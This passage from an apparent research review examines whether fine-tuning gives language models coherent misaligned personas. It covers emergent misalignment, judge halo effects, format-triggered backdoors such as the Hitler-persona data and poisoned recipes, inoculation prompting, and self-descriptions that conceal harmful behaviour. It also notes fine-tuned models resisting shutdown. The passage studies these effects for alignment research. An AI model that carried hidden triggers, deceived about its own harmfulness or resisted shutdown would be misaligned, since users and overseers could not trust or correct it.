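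Control fine-tunes can reveal this kind of mistake. Training Qwen3.5-9B on data designed to raise no particular trait moved it in the same directions, but by less. The three changes were 0.15, 0.15 and −0.34, compared with averages of 0.72, 0.56 and −0.99 after training on other traits. Comparing a run with a neutral control therefore removes some of the general drift but can leave much of it. Comparing it with runs that targeted unrelated traits is a stricter check.

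Neutral training data can also shift a model toward the traits of the model that wrote it. In an earlier version of the experiment, this shift was strong when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on data from Qwen3-8B, with a correlation of 0.90, but no clearer than chance when it was trained on data from Nemotron. Control data should therefore come from the same model as the harmful data.

### How human the pattern is

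Since a persona is supposed to be a character learned largely from human writing, its traits might go together as they do in people. Hunter and colleagues tested this by matching the model traits to constructs from human personality research and predicting that raising one trait would change another in proportion to the human correlation. Over 1,909 pairs of a trained and a measured trait, pooled across the three models, the predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of about 0.32. For the 58 pairs with the strongest human evidence, the correlation was about 0.41.

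Hunter and colleagues describe this as roughly half of the predictable signal, because the models' own spillover patterns correlate with one another at only about 0.69. The comparison is less favorable when the correlations are squared. The human-based predictions share about 10 percent of the variance in ranks with the results, while another model's spillover pattern shares 48 percent. The predictions were also only indirectly based on human data. Claude Opus 5.5 built the full matrix from a written summary of the research and loadings it set by hand, so some of the errors may come from how Claude built the matrix.

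Training on cooperation made the models less agreeable and less caring, the opposite of the human pattern. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, about as predicted, but training on narcissism barely changed honesty and humility (−0.08). Human correlations are symmetric, so they cannot predict this difference. A single dimension underlying both traits can't easily explain it either, because training on either trait should then have moved the other.

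A factor analysis of 19 of the traits also found more than one dimension. After subtracting each method's average spillover, Hunter and colleagues found three factors that together explained about half of the variance. One grouped narcissism, power-seeking and sycophancy. Another had agreeableness and care for the user at one end and punitiveness and spite at the other, and the last combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. The same factors appeared in all three models. If every run had selected from a fixed set of characters, the set would need at least four characters to produce three factors. However, this analysis combined all the training and prompting methods. There were only 14 to 18 ordinary fine-tuning runs per model, and these supported only one or two factors.

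This modestly supports the persona account, since traits move in groups that partly resemble human ones. But fine-tuning and GRPO produced rather different spillover from the same target traits, with a correlation of 0.42, and Hunter and colleagues note that the persona selection model does not explain why the method should matter. They also ran each combination of trait, method and model with only one seed, so some of the odd pairs may be due to chance.

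### Training on a character

Hunter and colleagues gave their models examples of one trait and measured the others. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, worked with fewer traits and mostly measured the one they had trained. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant, with 6,000 answers for each trait in each domain. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on one trait in one domain at a time.

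The trained trait carried over to the other domains. A model that had learned sycophancy from health questions, for instance, also flattered users who asked about cars. The sycophantic and hallucinating models showed their traits strongly, the evil models less so.

Su and colleagues also compared the evil models with models trained on incorrect advice. The evil models gave far more misaligned answers but scored almost the same as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The incorrect-advice models showed almost no misalignment, and their knowledge scores fell. This is evidence that general damage didn't cause the evil models' behavior, because damage should have lowered their knowledge scores too.

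A single trait that carries over to new topics is much weaker evidence for a persona than several traits that shift together, yet it fits Su and colleagues' definition of a "character" as a stable tendency across contexts. To show that the traits form a cluster, they would need to report how sycophantic the evil model became, how often it invented facts, and the same for every other pair of traits. They mention that in a related experiment the traits they had not targeted stayed low. That is consistent with a change in one trait, but it doesn't rule out a persona, because an evil character has no particular reason to flatter anyone.

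The training data are also less narrow than their topics. GPT-5 was already playing a character when it wrote the answers, so each example may show that character's tone and values as well as the intended trait.

### When the judge creates the correlation

In all of these experiments, a language model scored the answers, so a halo effect could have produced some of the correlations. Suppose that the true traits tᵢ are unrelated and that g is the judge's overall impression, with variance 1. The scores are then

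xᵢ = tᵢ + hᵢg + eᵢ,

where hᵢ is how much the impression affects the score for trait i. If g is unrelated to the true traits and the errors, any two scores have covariance hᵢhⱼ. This is the one-factor formula yet again, so a judge with a halo can make unrelated traits look like a single dimension, with every tetrad equal to zero.

The effect can be large. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 score summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in one output. GPT-4's scores correlated with one another at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. Changing the order of the qualities changed the results, which suggests that GPT-4 based its later scores partly on its earlier ones.

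Newer judges seem to do better, but the problem remains. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays and measured how strongly their sub-scores correlated beyond what essay quality explained. Requesting each sub-score separately reduced the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 in a group of cheaper judges. He found no credible evidence that the models have a stronger halo effect than trained human graders, but he considers the question unresolved.

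Separate requests are therefore a sensible minimum, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses them by default for this reason. They can't fully remove the halo effect, because the judge still reads the whole answer each time. A hostile sentence in an otherwise true answer may lower its honesty score even if the judge is asked only about honesty.

Researchers can measure the halo effect directly by giving the judge pairs of answers that contain the same facts, one polite and one hostile. Any difference in the honesty scores is due to the halo effect. Using a different judge for each trait also helps if the judges don't share a bias. Hunter and colleagues had a second model rescore 1,200 answers with the same instructions, and the two judges' scores correlated at 0.92. This shows the scores are repeatable, but two judges' scores can also match because the same irrelevant features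 affect both.

The strongest check is to replace some of the judge's scores with counts that need no judge, such as how many hidden tests the model's code passes or how often its reports contradict the log. If hostility correlates with judged dishonesty but not with how often the reports contradict the log, much of the cluster may be an artifact of the judge's scoring.

Shared methods distort ordinary benchmarks too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, produced rankings closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks.

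The judge must also stay the same throughout the study. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points on one task. Sunkavalli found that moving to a newer version of the same judge lowered essay grades by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If a lab scores the original model in March and the fine-tuned one in June, a judge update in between could make every trait appear to change at once.

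### How much consistency to expect

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a persona because its traits vary too much between contexts. To measure how much people's traits vary, psychologists divide a score into a stable part (trait), a part that depends on the occasion (state) and measurement error. The share that is stable is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error)).

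Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, estimated how much psychological traits vary between people and within the same person, using three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users. They used two methods to extract features from each post, then had GPT-4o infer the user's scores on 26 psychological dimensions. The average intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variation between persons, was 0.26 with one method and 0.28 with the other, so 72 to 74 percent of the variation was within persons.

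That figure probably overestimates how much people really change because, as Harry and Feng note, it includes measurement error, which may be large. The two methods' scores for the same dimension correlated at only 0.06 on average. Harry and colleagues argue that noise would not have produced such similar ICCs for 26 dimensions, but it would have if every dimension had a similar amount of noise. The general point is safer because the personality research that Harry and Feng review also supports it.

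A low ICC makes a single context a poor guide, but averaging over several contexts corrects for this. If the ICC for one context is 0.27, the reliability of an average over k similar contexts is

k × 0.27 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.27),

which is 0.79 for ten contexts. A character could therefore look inconsistent on any two prompts and still differ reliably from the Assistant over ten.

Very uniform behavior isn't necessarily a sign of a persona, either. Harry and Feng found that models instructed to play fixed personas behaved almost the same in every situation, while real people varied far more. A fine-tuned model that is equally hostile everywhere may be exaggerating one trait.

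Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times in the same context, which they can't do with a person. The spread of the answers shows how much the model's behavior varies when the situation stays the same. Researchers can then subtract the control model's average in each context from the fine-tuned model's to get a profile of where the fine-tuned model changed most. For a malicious character, lying should increase most where it helps the character. The profile should also reappear when researchers repeat the training with a different seed. If the second model lies in different situations from the first, either the profile was mostly noise or the two runs produced different characters.

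## Ruling out style and surface statistics

A model fine-tuned on sarcastic, harmful financial advice might score high on hostility, dishonesty and power-seeking in many contexts. These scores could reflect a malicious character, or only a change of tone or copied training answers. To tell which, researchers can vary style, content and format one at a time.

### Five controls

Researchers can isolate the effect of sarcasm by training another model on advice that is equally sarcastic but sound. If this model also scores high on all three traits, the style is enough to produce the cluster, which is evidence against a persona. A small rise in the scores is harder to interpret, because sarcastic people may differ from polite ones in more than style.

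Researchers can also keep the harmful advice and remove the sarcasm, so the training answers read like an ordinary assistant's. A malicious adviser can be polite, so a persona should survive this change. If the cluster disappears, the model probably learned a tone. If the cluster only shrinks, as misalignment did when Li and colleagues turned advice into code, the style or format explains part of the cluster.

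An easier check is to rewrite the model's answers before scoring them, without changing the model. A second model restates each answer in plain prose, keeping every fact and recommendation, and the judge scores only the restated version. If the scores fall to the original model's level, the earlier scores reflected the answers' tone (a halo effect), and the cluster is not evidence of a persona. The rewriting model can spoil this test by softening harmful advice, so researchers should first try it on answers they know to be harmful and check that the harm is still there.

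Researchers can test whether a model is merely copying its training data by using prompts far from the training format. For example, they might give a model trained on short questions about money a long letter about a family dispute. If the traits appear only on prompts that resemble the training data, the model has not taken on a character that is consistent across contexts. Li and colleagues measured distance using only the original model's activations, so researchers can choose the distant prompts before any training.

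The remaining control uses the format of the training prompts without any hint of the character, for example by asking for a lasagna recipe in exactly the same layout. If this prompt brings out the traits but an ordinarily worded question about the character's supposed aims does not, the traits depend on the layout. This is evidence against a persona that is present in every context, but the layout could still trigger one.

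### Training on style alone

An independent researcher used profanity as the style control. They had one model write answers about Wikipedia topics and another add swearing without changing the facts, then filtered out rewrites that introduced hostility or other problems. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on about 2,000 profane answers and another on the originals.

The judge rated many of the profane model's answers as misaligned, including a harmless description of a seed vault that received 10 out of 100. Telling the judge to ignore profanity reduced this bias but did not remove it. The researcher then read the 75 worst-scoring answers and found 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 selfish. The model trained on the original versions gave no malicious answers.

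Most of the apparent misalignment was therefore in the model's tone, though its values may also have shifted a little. The researcher thought all the answers fit someone who swears a lot. That judgment is weak evidence of a change in values, because the researcher knew which model had written the answers and the profane model was also less coherent.

*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B models fine-tuned on several benign datasets seemed emergently misaligned under the usual evaluation. Manual examination showed that the evaluation overestimated the effect because it counted several types of response that did not fit the definition of emergent misalignment.

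A model's style can also change without its values changing. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) included a control model fine-tuned on 3,300 human-written instructions and responses. The only trait it learned was a harmless tendency to give more thorough answers.

Training on taste may have a larger effect. Vetter and colleagues cite work by Woodruff (2025) in which fine-tuning on purely aesthetic preferences led to emergent misalignment. This result does not show that style alone can change a model's values, because a model that learns to prefer one kind of art to another has learned something about what a character likes rather than how it speaks.

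### Archaic bird names

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) contains two of the best tests of the style explanation. In one, a model trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. Marks and colleagues report that it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct only from 1876 to 1889.

An old-fashioned style cannot produce that number. A text can imitate the style of a period without showing knowledge of it. In an example from *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Claude Opus 5 correctly identified an imitation of an old fashion column because the column praised the "light and graceful effect" of the clothes without naming a sleeve or a cut. The imitation sounded right but lacked the knowledge a real fashion writer would have shown.

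The model could also answer that there are 38 states without representing a particular person with beliefs. It read many 19th-century documents during pre-training, and old bird names are common in them. Fine-tuning may have made it continue every conversation as if the text came from such a document. The table compares this explanation with a change of style. Only the answer about 38 states is a reported result, and the other rows are answers researchers could look for.

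| Held-out answer | Could a period style explain it? | Could imitation of old documents explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal phrasing and obsolete words | Yes | Yes |
| The United States has 38 states | No | Yes |
| A medical belief that doctors later abandoned | No | Yes |
| Answers about states, rulers and inventions that all point to the same few years | No | Only partly, because old documents come from many different years |
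| Confusion when the user mentions a computer | No | Unlikely, because old documents never mention one |
| An account of who the speaker is, which later answers respect | No | Unlikely over a long conversation |

The last three answers would be the best evidence for a character who believes it lives in the 19th century, because each requires the model to apply one belief about the date, or about itself, to situations that old documents do not cover.

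Researchers can also test whether the model holds the beliefs of the persona's period or is simply wrong more often. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes such a test, built around Charles Darwin. One set contains 120 statements that Darwin would have recognized as false in about 1882. A separate set contains claims that people of his time believed but that are now known to be false. A model with Darwin's beliefs should reject the first set and accept the second, while a model that has merely become less accurate should treat both sets alike.

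Suitable questions exist for other periods too. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) uses 250 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, on subjects that people now understand differently. One passage describes Alsace as part of Germany, and another concerns beriberi, a nutritional deficiency then often blamed on a fungus. The researchers fine-tuned five versions of GPT-4o-mini on questions and answers from these passages, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The same setup could show whether training a model on some of a period's beliefs also leads it to express others.

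### How many of the answers show a character

An overall rate of "19th-century answers" can include many that don't show a coherent persona. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a later experiment with a 19th-century persona, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label each response as an ordinary model answer or a 19th-century one. The researchers then read 220 responses from Gemma-3-4b-it models that Claude had labeled as 19th-century, without knowing which model had produced each one. The main rater found a coherent persona in 55.5 percent of them. Much of the rest contained archaic or historical fragments with no consistent character.

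The share of responses counted as showing a persona also depends on how strictly raters judge coherence. Two raters read the same 40 responses. The main rater found a persona in 47.5 percent of them, and a stricter rater found one in 27.5 percent. If the ratio between the two raters held for all 220 responses, the stricter rater would have accepted about 32 percent. So if a model reportedly gave 19th-century answers 60 percent of the time, only about 19 percent of all its answers could have shown a persona by the stricter standard.

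Repeating the training is just as important. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for small datasets that read like ordinary training data but cause unexpected behavior. They found at least 500 for each of eight behaviors, including answering as if living in the 19th century. Of the datasets for that behavior, 85 percent also worked on all five other models they tried. But some datasets in the collection lost their effect when the team trained on them again, and they note that Betley's group saw the same problem.

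Machine-learning researchers who read 64 of the datasets named a behavior that the data caused in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for random guesses. They should have done much better if the datasets had an obvious period style or contained threats and confessions. This result makes simple copying a less plausible explanation, but it does not rule out surface statistics, because the data may still contain regularities that readers do not notice.

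Most of the datasets also caused more than one of the eight behaviors. Of the 64 datasets that people read, 67 percent made the model resist shutdown more often, and Ye and colleagues think fine-tuning had simply made it more willing to engage with such questions. If a model with 19th-century habits also resists shutdown, the two behaviors may be unrelated.

### Harmless facts about Hitler

Style is an even less likely explanation in the other experiment by Betley's group. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the data contain 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as the assistant's favorite composer. Each of these questions includes an instruction to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker. Another 3,000 examples pair ordinary tasks with the model's own answers.

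After this training, GPT-4.1 normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a prompt asked for the special format, it answered as Hitler would and became broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training and found that, in this format, the models called themselves Hitler 31 percent of the time and gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11 percent of the time.

A period style could explain a stiff or dated phrase, but not why the model gives Hitler's name, adds further details of his life or gives misaligned answers. Knowledge of his biography could explain the name and the details, since the model may be treating the questions as a quiz about an unnamed person. It would not explain the misaligned answers, because identifying Hitler doesn't require sharing his opinions.

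The misaligned answers are better evidence of a character with beliefs, because the standard questions are not about Hitler's life. But a model could still answer "What would you do as ruler of the world?" by recalling what he did. Researchers should also ask for judgments that are not in any biography, such as whether a town should let a refugee family open a shop, or what the speaker thinks of social media. If the answers follow from the same few convictions however the questions are worded, recalled facts alone do not explain them.

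A third model from this line of research learned only to answer numbers with cities. Asked for a place related to the number 91, it replied "Danzig", the German name of a city that is now in Poland. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* reports that the model brought up German nationalism and Germany's imperial and Nazi-era history, although the training data contained no nationalist text. One-word answers have almost no style to copy. But "Danzig" often appears in writing about that history, so the model may have learned to bring up the topic without adopting nationalist views. Researchers would have to test whether it defends nationalism or only mentions it.

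### Human-written documents and synthetic answers

Vetter and colleagues came closest to changing the format while keeping the content. They took SAE latents that cause misalignment and used them to find web documents with matching themes, such as villains and domination. For three of these latents, they turned the documents into training data in two ways.

In the human-written version, a model wrote a prompt for each document, and GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the text while preserving its content, tone and meaning. In the synthetic version, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new instruction and response, using the document only as inspiration. Only the synthetic pairs reliably caused emergent misalignment.

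The difference is less clear than it looks, because an answer counts as misaligned only if it is coherent, and training on the documents made many answers incoherent. The table gives the results for 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate (the size of each training step). The last column divides the misalignment rate by the share of answers that were coherent.

| Model and training data | Misaligned, of all answers | Incoherent | Misaligned, of coherent answers |
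|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, human-written | 4.58% | 32.08% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, synthetic | 10.42% | 9.58% | 11.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, human-written | 2.29% | 73.33% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, synthetic | 6.25% | 16.25% | 7.5% |

Among coherent answers, the gap between the synthetic pairs and the documents shrinks for Gemma 3 and disappears for Gemma 2. The main advantage of the synthetic pairs may therefore be that models stay coherent while learning from them. This result does not show that the documents are equally effective, because the few coherent answers from a badly disrupted model may not be typical.

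When Vetter and colleagues made synthetic pairs from random documents, Gemma 3's misalignment rate was 3.96 percent instead of 10.42, and Gemma 2's was 3.75 percent instead of 6.25. They conclude that content contributes the larger share of the effect, which is true of Gemma 3 but not of Gemma 2, where the random documents produced 60 percent of the full rate. Even without the villains, then, form matters a great deal in at least one model.

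"Form" covers three things here: the synthetic responses answer a request directly, a language model phrased them, and they may recommend harm more openly than the documents did. Vetter and colleagues do not establish which of these matters. They suggest testing instructions and responses written by people, which would keep the format but remove the model's phrasing.

Dependence on format is not by itself evidence against a persona, because a harmful reply to a user is evidence about the Assistant, while a web page about a villain is evidence about the villain. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pairs attach a character from pre-training to the assistant's role. Simple copying explains the results less well. Models trained on the raw documents did copy the surface, often producing text that resembled web pages, but they did not become reliably misaligned.

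### The argument from inoculation prompting

The best argument against copying comes from experiments that keep the training responses the same and change only the prompts. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction that requests or excuses the unwanted behavior. Dubiński and colleagues describe work by Tan and colleagues (2025), who added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code data. The trained models showed less misalignment on the standard questions, which did not include the instruction.

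Both sets of training data contain the same insecure code, so they should have had the same effect if the models were only copying features of that code. The persona selection model can explain why the effects differed, because writing insecure code on request is little evidence of malice.

Suppose again that a competent helper writes vulnerable code 5 percent of the time when nobody asks for it, and a malicious character does so 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious character over the helper by 16. If the prompt requests insecure code and both would write it 80 percent of the time, the factor is 1, and the example is not evidence for either one.

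### When the behavior depends on a cue

A defender of the copying explanation can reply that a model learns which responses go with which prompts. If every training prompt contains the same instruction, the model may learn to misbehave only when it sees similar text. It would then behave well on the standard questions because they lack such text.

Dubiński and colleagues found strong support for this reply. They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested them with harmless system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message). Prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out substantial misalignment. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

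This result is also hard to reconcile with the Bayesian explanation. If the instruction fully explained the insecure code, the examples should not have made the Assistant seem malicious when it was told to be truthful.

Dubiński and colleagues found an even clearer case with the Hitler data, where they added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. Seven of the ten trained models gave Hitler's name in at most 1 percent of answers when tested without this instruction. With it, the rate was close to 100 percent, excluding one model in which the inoculation had failed. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also led models to give Hitler's name at substantial rates.

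If the model chose its character by the meaning of the prompt, it should not respond this way to the opposite instruction. Shared wording seems to be the trigger. However, a superficial trigger can still activate a character that is not superficial. In the right format, the model gives misaligned answers that appear nowhere in the 90 biographical facts, so copying the training answers cannot explain them.

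Topics can work as cues too. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user felt bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The fine-tuned model was as truthful as the original GPT-4o on a standard test that didn't mention the sea, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

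The cue need not have much meaning. The talk *Emergent Misalignment* describes models trained on number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil. The sequences included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained models gave misaligned answers when the test prompts were formatted like the training data.

Dubiński and colleagues call such behaviors "conditional personas". A conditional persona is narrower than one that holds across contexts, but it could still be more than a habit. Researchers can test this by keeping the cue in every prompt and varying everything else. If the model is deceptive, hostile and consistent about its identity across many topics, the cue may select a character. If it misbehaves only on questions close to the training examples, copying from those examples is the better explanation.

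The effect of a cue depends on the model being trained and on which model wrote the training data. With prompts that resembled the educational insecure-code data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-4o. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong trivia answers with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. That exact prompt produced misalignment 11.6 percent of the time when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, and 21.6 percent when Qwen3-32B had written them. With the answers GPT-4.1 wrote, similar or opposite prompts produced no misalignment.

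Cues can also enter the data by accident. An independent researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 helpful conversations without noticing that the software had added "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" to every one. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 4.99 percent of the time with that sentence and 2.08 percent without it. The original model gave none in either case. Two more training runs showed the same pattern.

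The sentence could matter because it names an identity or because it was in every training example. The researcher proposed four replacements that would help distinguish these explanations: another company's model name, the words "You are Qwen" alone, meaningless text of the same length, and no system prompt. If meaningless text worked as well as another model's name, the effect would depend on the prompt's form rather than on the identity the model adopts.

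## Asking the model to describe itself

A persona includes a self-conception, so a model with a new persona should describe itself in ways that fit its new behavior and stay much the same across questions. A style or an isolated habit doesn't need a self-conception, so a model that has learned to swear, or to leave security holes in code, can still describe itself exactly as it did before. A new and consistent self-description is therefore evidence for a persona.

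### Introspection and speaking in character

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice might call itself harmful for two reasons. It might be introspecting, in which case its answer depends on its access to its own internal states or tendencies. Or it might be speaking in character. A model enacting a malicious character can write what that character would say about itself, just as an actor playing a murderer can confess on stage without examining his own past.

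To meet the persona criterion, the character's statements about itself must fit with its other behavior, which they can do even if the model has no access to its internal states. Introspection alone would not be enough, because a model with one raised harmfulness direction might detect the change and report it accurately without taking on a new character.

Researchers still dispute whether models can introspect. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations predicted it better than other models trained on the same data did. Changing a model's behavior also changed its predictions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* describes an experiment by Lindsey, who added the vector for a concept to a model's activations. The model reported the concept about 20 percent of the time, and never in the control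 trials.

Ordinary self-descriptions seem to contain much less self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with measured behavior. The average correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but a model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its own behavior just as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (0.35).

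These results make self-description a poor way to predict behavior. They don't undermine the persona criterion, because a character can describe itself inaccurately. They also suggest a control, which is to ask the fine-tuned model the same questions about AI assistants in general. If it now rates all AI systems as harmful, fine-tuning may have changed how it represents AI as a whole rather than how it represents itself.

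Researchers should also measure self-description and behavior in separate conversations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that the two can agree because a stable state of the model shapes both, or only because the self-description is still in the prompt when the model acts. Researchers need to test behavior even when the self-description is stable. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), models gave stable answers to personality questionnaires, but these answers did not consistently predict what the models did in tasks.

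### Ways to ask

The most direct test is to have the model rate itself on a scale. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) used four formats. In three of them, the model chose between two words such as "harmless" and "harmful", gave a number, or said how far it agreed with a statement about itself. In the fourth, it answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each assigned to one of the traits. The format affected the result. Models trained on false trivia rated themselves most misaligned when choosing between words and least misaligned when giving a number.

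Researchers can also show the model two descriptions of AI systems and ask which it resembles. In a recognition test, they show it two answers to the same question, one of them its own, and ask which it would be more likely to write. In a prediction test, the model estimates the score a judge will give its answer.

All of these tests limit the model to a few possible answers. An open question such as "Who are you?" is harder to score, but it lets the model name an identity the researchers had not thought of.

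### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

Weckauff and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 32B all of these tests except the open question. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of six harmful datasets and scored the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. For the choice between descriptions, they used 150 pairs, each with an aligned description (such as a cautious assistant that challenges stereotypes) and a misaligned one (such as an AI that considers gender equality unnecessary). They asked about each pair ten times, varied the order and took the majority choice.

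They then repeated the test on Llama 3.1 70B, with these results:

| Fine-tuning data | Prompts with a harmful answer in ten runs (Qwen) | Chose the misaligned description (Qwen) | Chose the misaligned description (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
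| Security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first three models "coherent-persona" because their self-descriptions match their harmful behavior, and they call the last three "inverted-persona". The same split appeared in a second model family, which suggests that the split depends on the training data. They could not identify which property of the data causes it, and they used only one seed.

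The inverted-persona models' self-descriptions changed somewhat. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the original Qwen rated itself 0.04, while these three models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41. The other test counted only the majority choice on each pair, which may have hidden a similar shift. If a model chose the misaligned description 20 percent of the time on every pair, that description would be the majority choice on only about one pair in 150.

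The insecure-code model's self-description may also be more accurate than it looks. The question was about "typical behaviour", but the 65 percent figure is based on only the worst of ten answers. If all prompts were equally risky, a model could reach that figure by giving harmful answers about 10 percent of the time. But this can't explain the split between the two groups, because the security and legal models were about as harmful as the models that called themselves misaligned.

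### What the recognition test measures

In the recognition test, the models trained on financial, sports and medical advice identified their own highly harmful answers as theirs 99, 93 and 88 percent of the time, but identified their own harmless answers at rates near or below chance. The insecure-code model identified 97 percent of its harmless answers as its own but only 14 percent of its highly harmful ones. The security and legal models followed the same pattern as the insecure-code model.

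These figures are little help in judging whether the models recognized their own writing. The original Qwen wrote the alternative answers, which were harmless if the fine-tuned model's answer was harmful, and vice versa. A model that recognized its own writing would have chosen it in both cases. The insecure-code model chose the harmless answer 97 percent of the time when that answer was its own and 86 percent of the time when the original Qwen had written it.

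The test therefore measures whether the model associates itself with harmful or harmless answers. This is nearly the same as choosing between the two descriptions, so the test is only weak independent evidence for the split. Researchers could improve it by pairing each answer with an equally harmful one from a different fine-tuned model.

The prediction test did not distinguish the groups. Every model overestimated how harmful its harmless answers were and underestimated how harmful its harmful ones were. A model that always guessed 3 on the five-point scale would make the same errors.

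### Is the coherent pattern a persona?

Even the coherent-persona models may not have a persona in the full sense. These tests all check, in some form, whether the model is harmful. If fine-tuning raised a single harmfulness dimension, that alone could lead the model to choose the harmful description and claim the harmful answers. Better evidence would come from asking about traits outside the training data, such as whether the speaker is patient, what it wants in the long run and whom it trusts. A character should answer these questions consistently, and its later behavior should match the answers.

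Answers to open questions so far suggest that misaligned models do not have a stable new identity. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each and grouped the answers by meaning. The original models' answers formed one or two groups, but most of the misaligned models gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer.

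A model with a persona could name the wrong developer, because a villain need not introduce itself as Qwen. Dozens of different answers are much harder to reconcile with a single persona. The models included Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on risky financial advice and on bad medical advice, two combinations that Weckauff and colleagues classed as coherent. A model can apparently pick the harmful description almost every time and still lack a stable identity. Similarly, Costa and Vicente's models gave less repeatable answers when playing assigned characters.

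Tagade and colleagues also found that most of the misaligned models could no longer tell their own news summaries from Claude's. This result is less relevant to the persona question, because a character doesn't have to recognize its own news summaries.

### Three readings of the mismatch

The inverted-persona models are harder to interpret. They may have no persona, only a harmful habit and some unrelated answers about themselves. They may instead enact a character that deceives others or flatters itself. Or fine-tuning may have changed their behavior but left the old Assistant's self-description unchanged.

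Weckauff and colleagues lean toward the third reading. They suggest that the insecure-code, security and legal data may have strengthened the traits behind harmful behavior without much strengthening those that affect self-description. In line with this, Tagade and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code still described itself consistently and named its real developer, but its answers became unstable when the prompt asked for a reply as a Python string. The old self-description may therefore persist in ordinary conversations but not in contexts that resemble the training data.

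Each reading predicts different results on tests that researchers could run:

| Reading | Is the self-description the same in every format? | Does the model internally treat "I am aligned" as true? | How does it rate its own harmful answers if told that another model wrote them? | Does it admit to harm when that serves its aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | No | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
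| A character that deceives others | Yes, while hiding the harm is useful | No | As harmful | Yes |
| A character that flatters itself | Yes | Yes | As more harmful than if told they are its own | No |
| The old Assistant's self-description | Yes, and it matches the original model's | Yes | As harmful, whoever wrote them | No |

A truth classifier, which tries to detect from a model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true, could help with the second question. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) applied several of these classifiers to open models that denied being sentient and found no sign that the models were lying. Before relying on one here, researchers would have to check that it still works after fine-tuning by testing it on statements they know to be true or false.

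For the third question, researchers need to know how much the original model's self-descriptions are already biased in its favor. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted harmful behavior less strongly for themselves than for a generic AI agent, by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of those models had no harmful fine-tuning, so a moderate bias doesn't require a new character.

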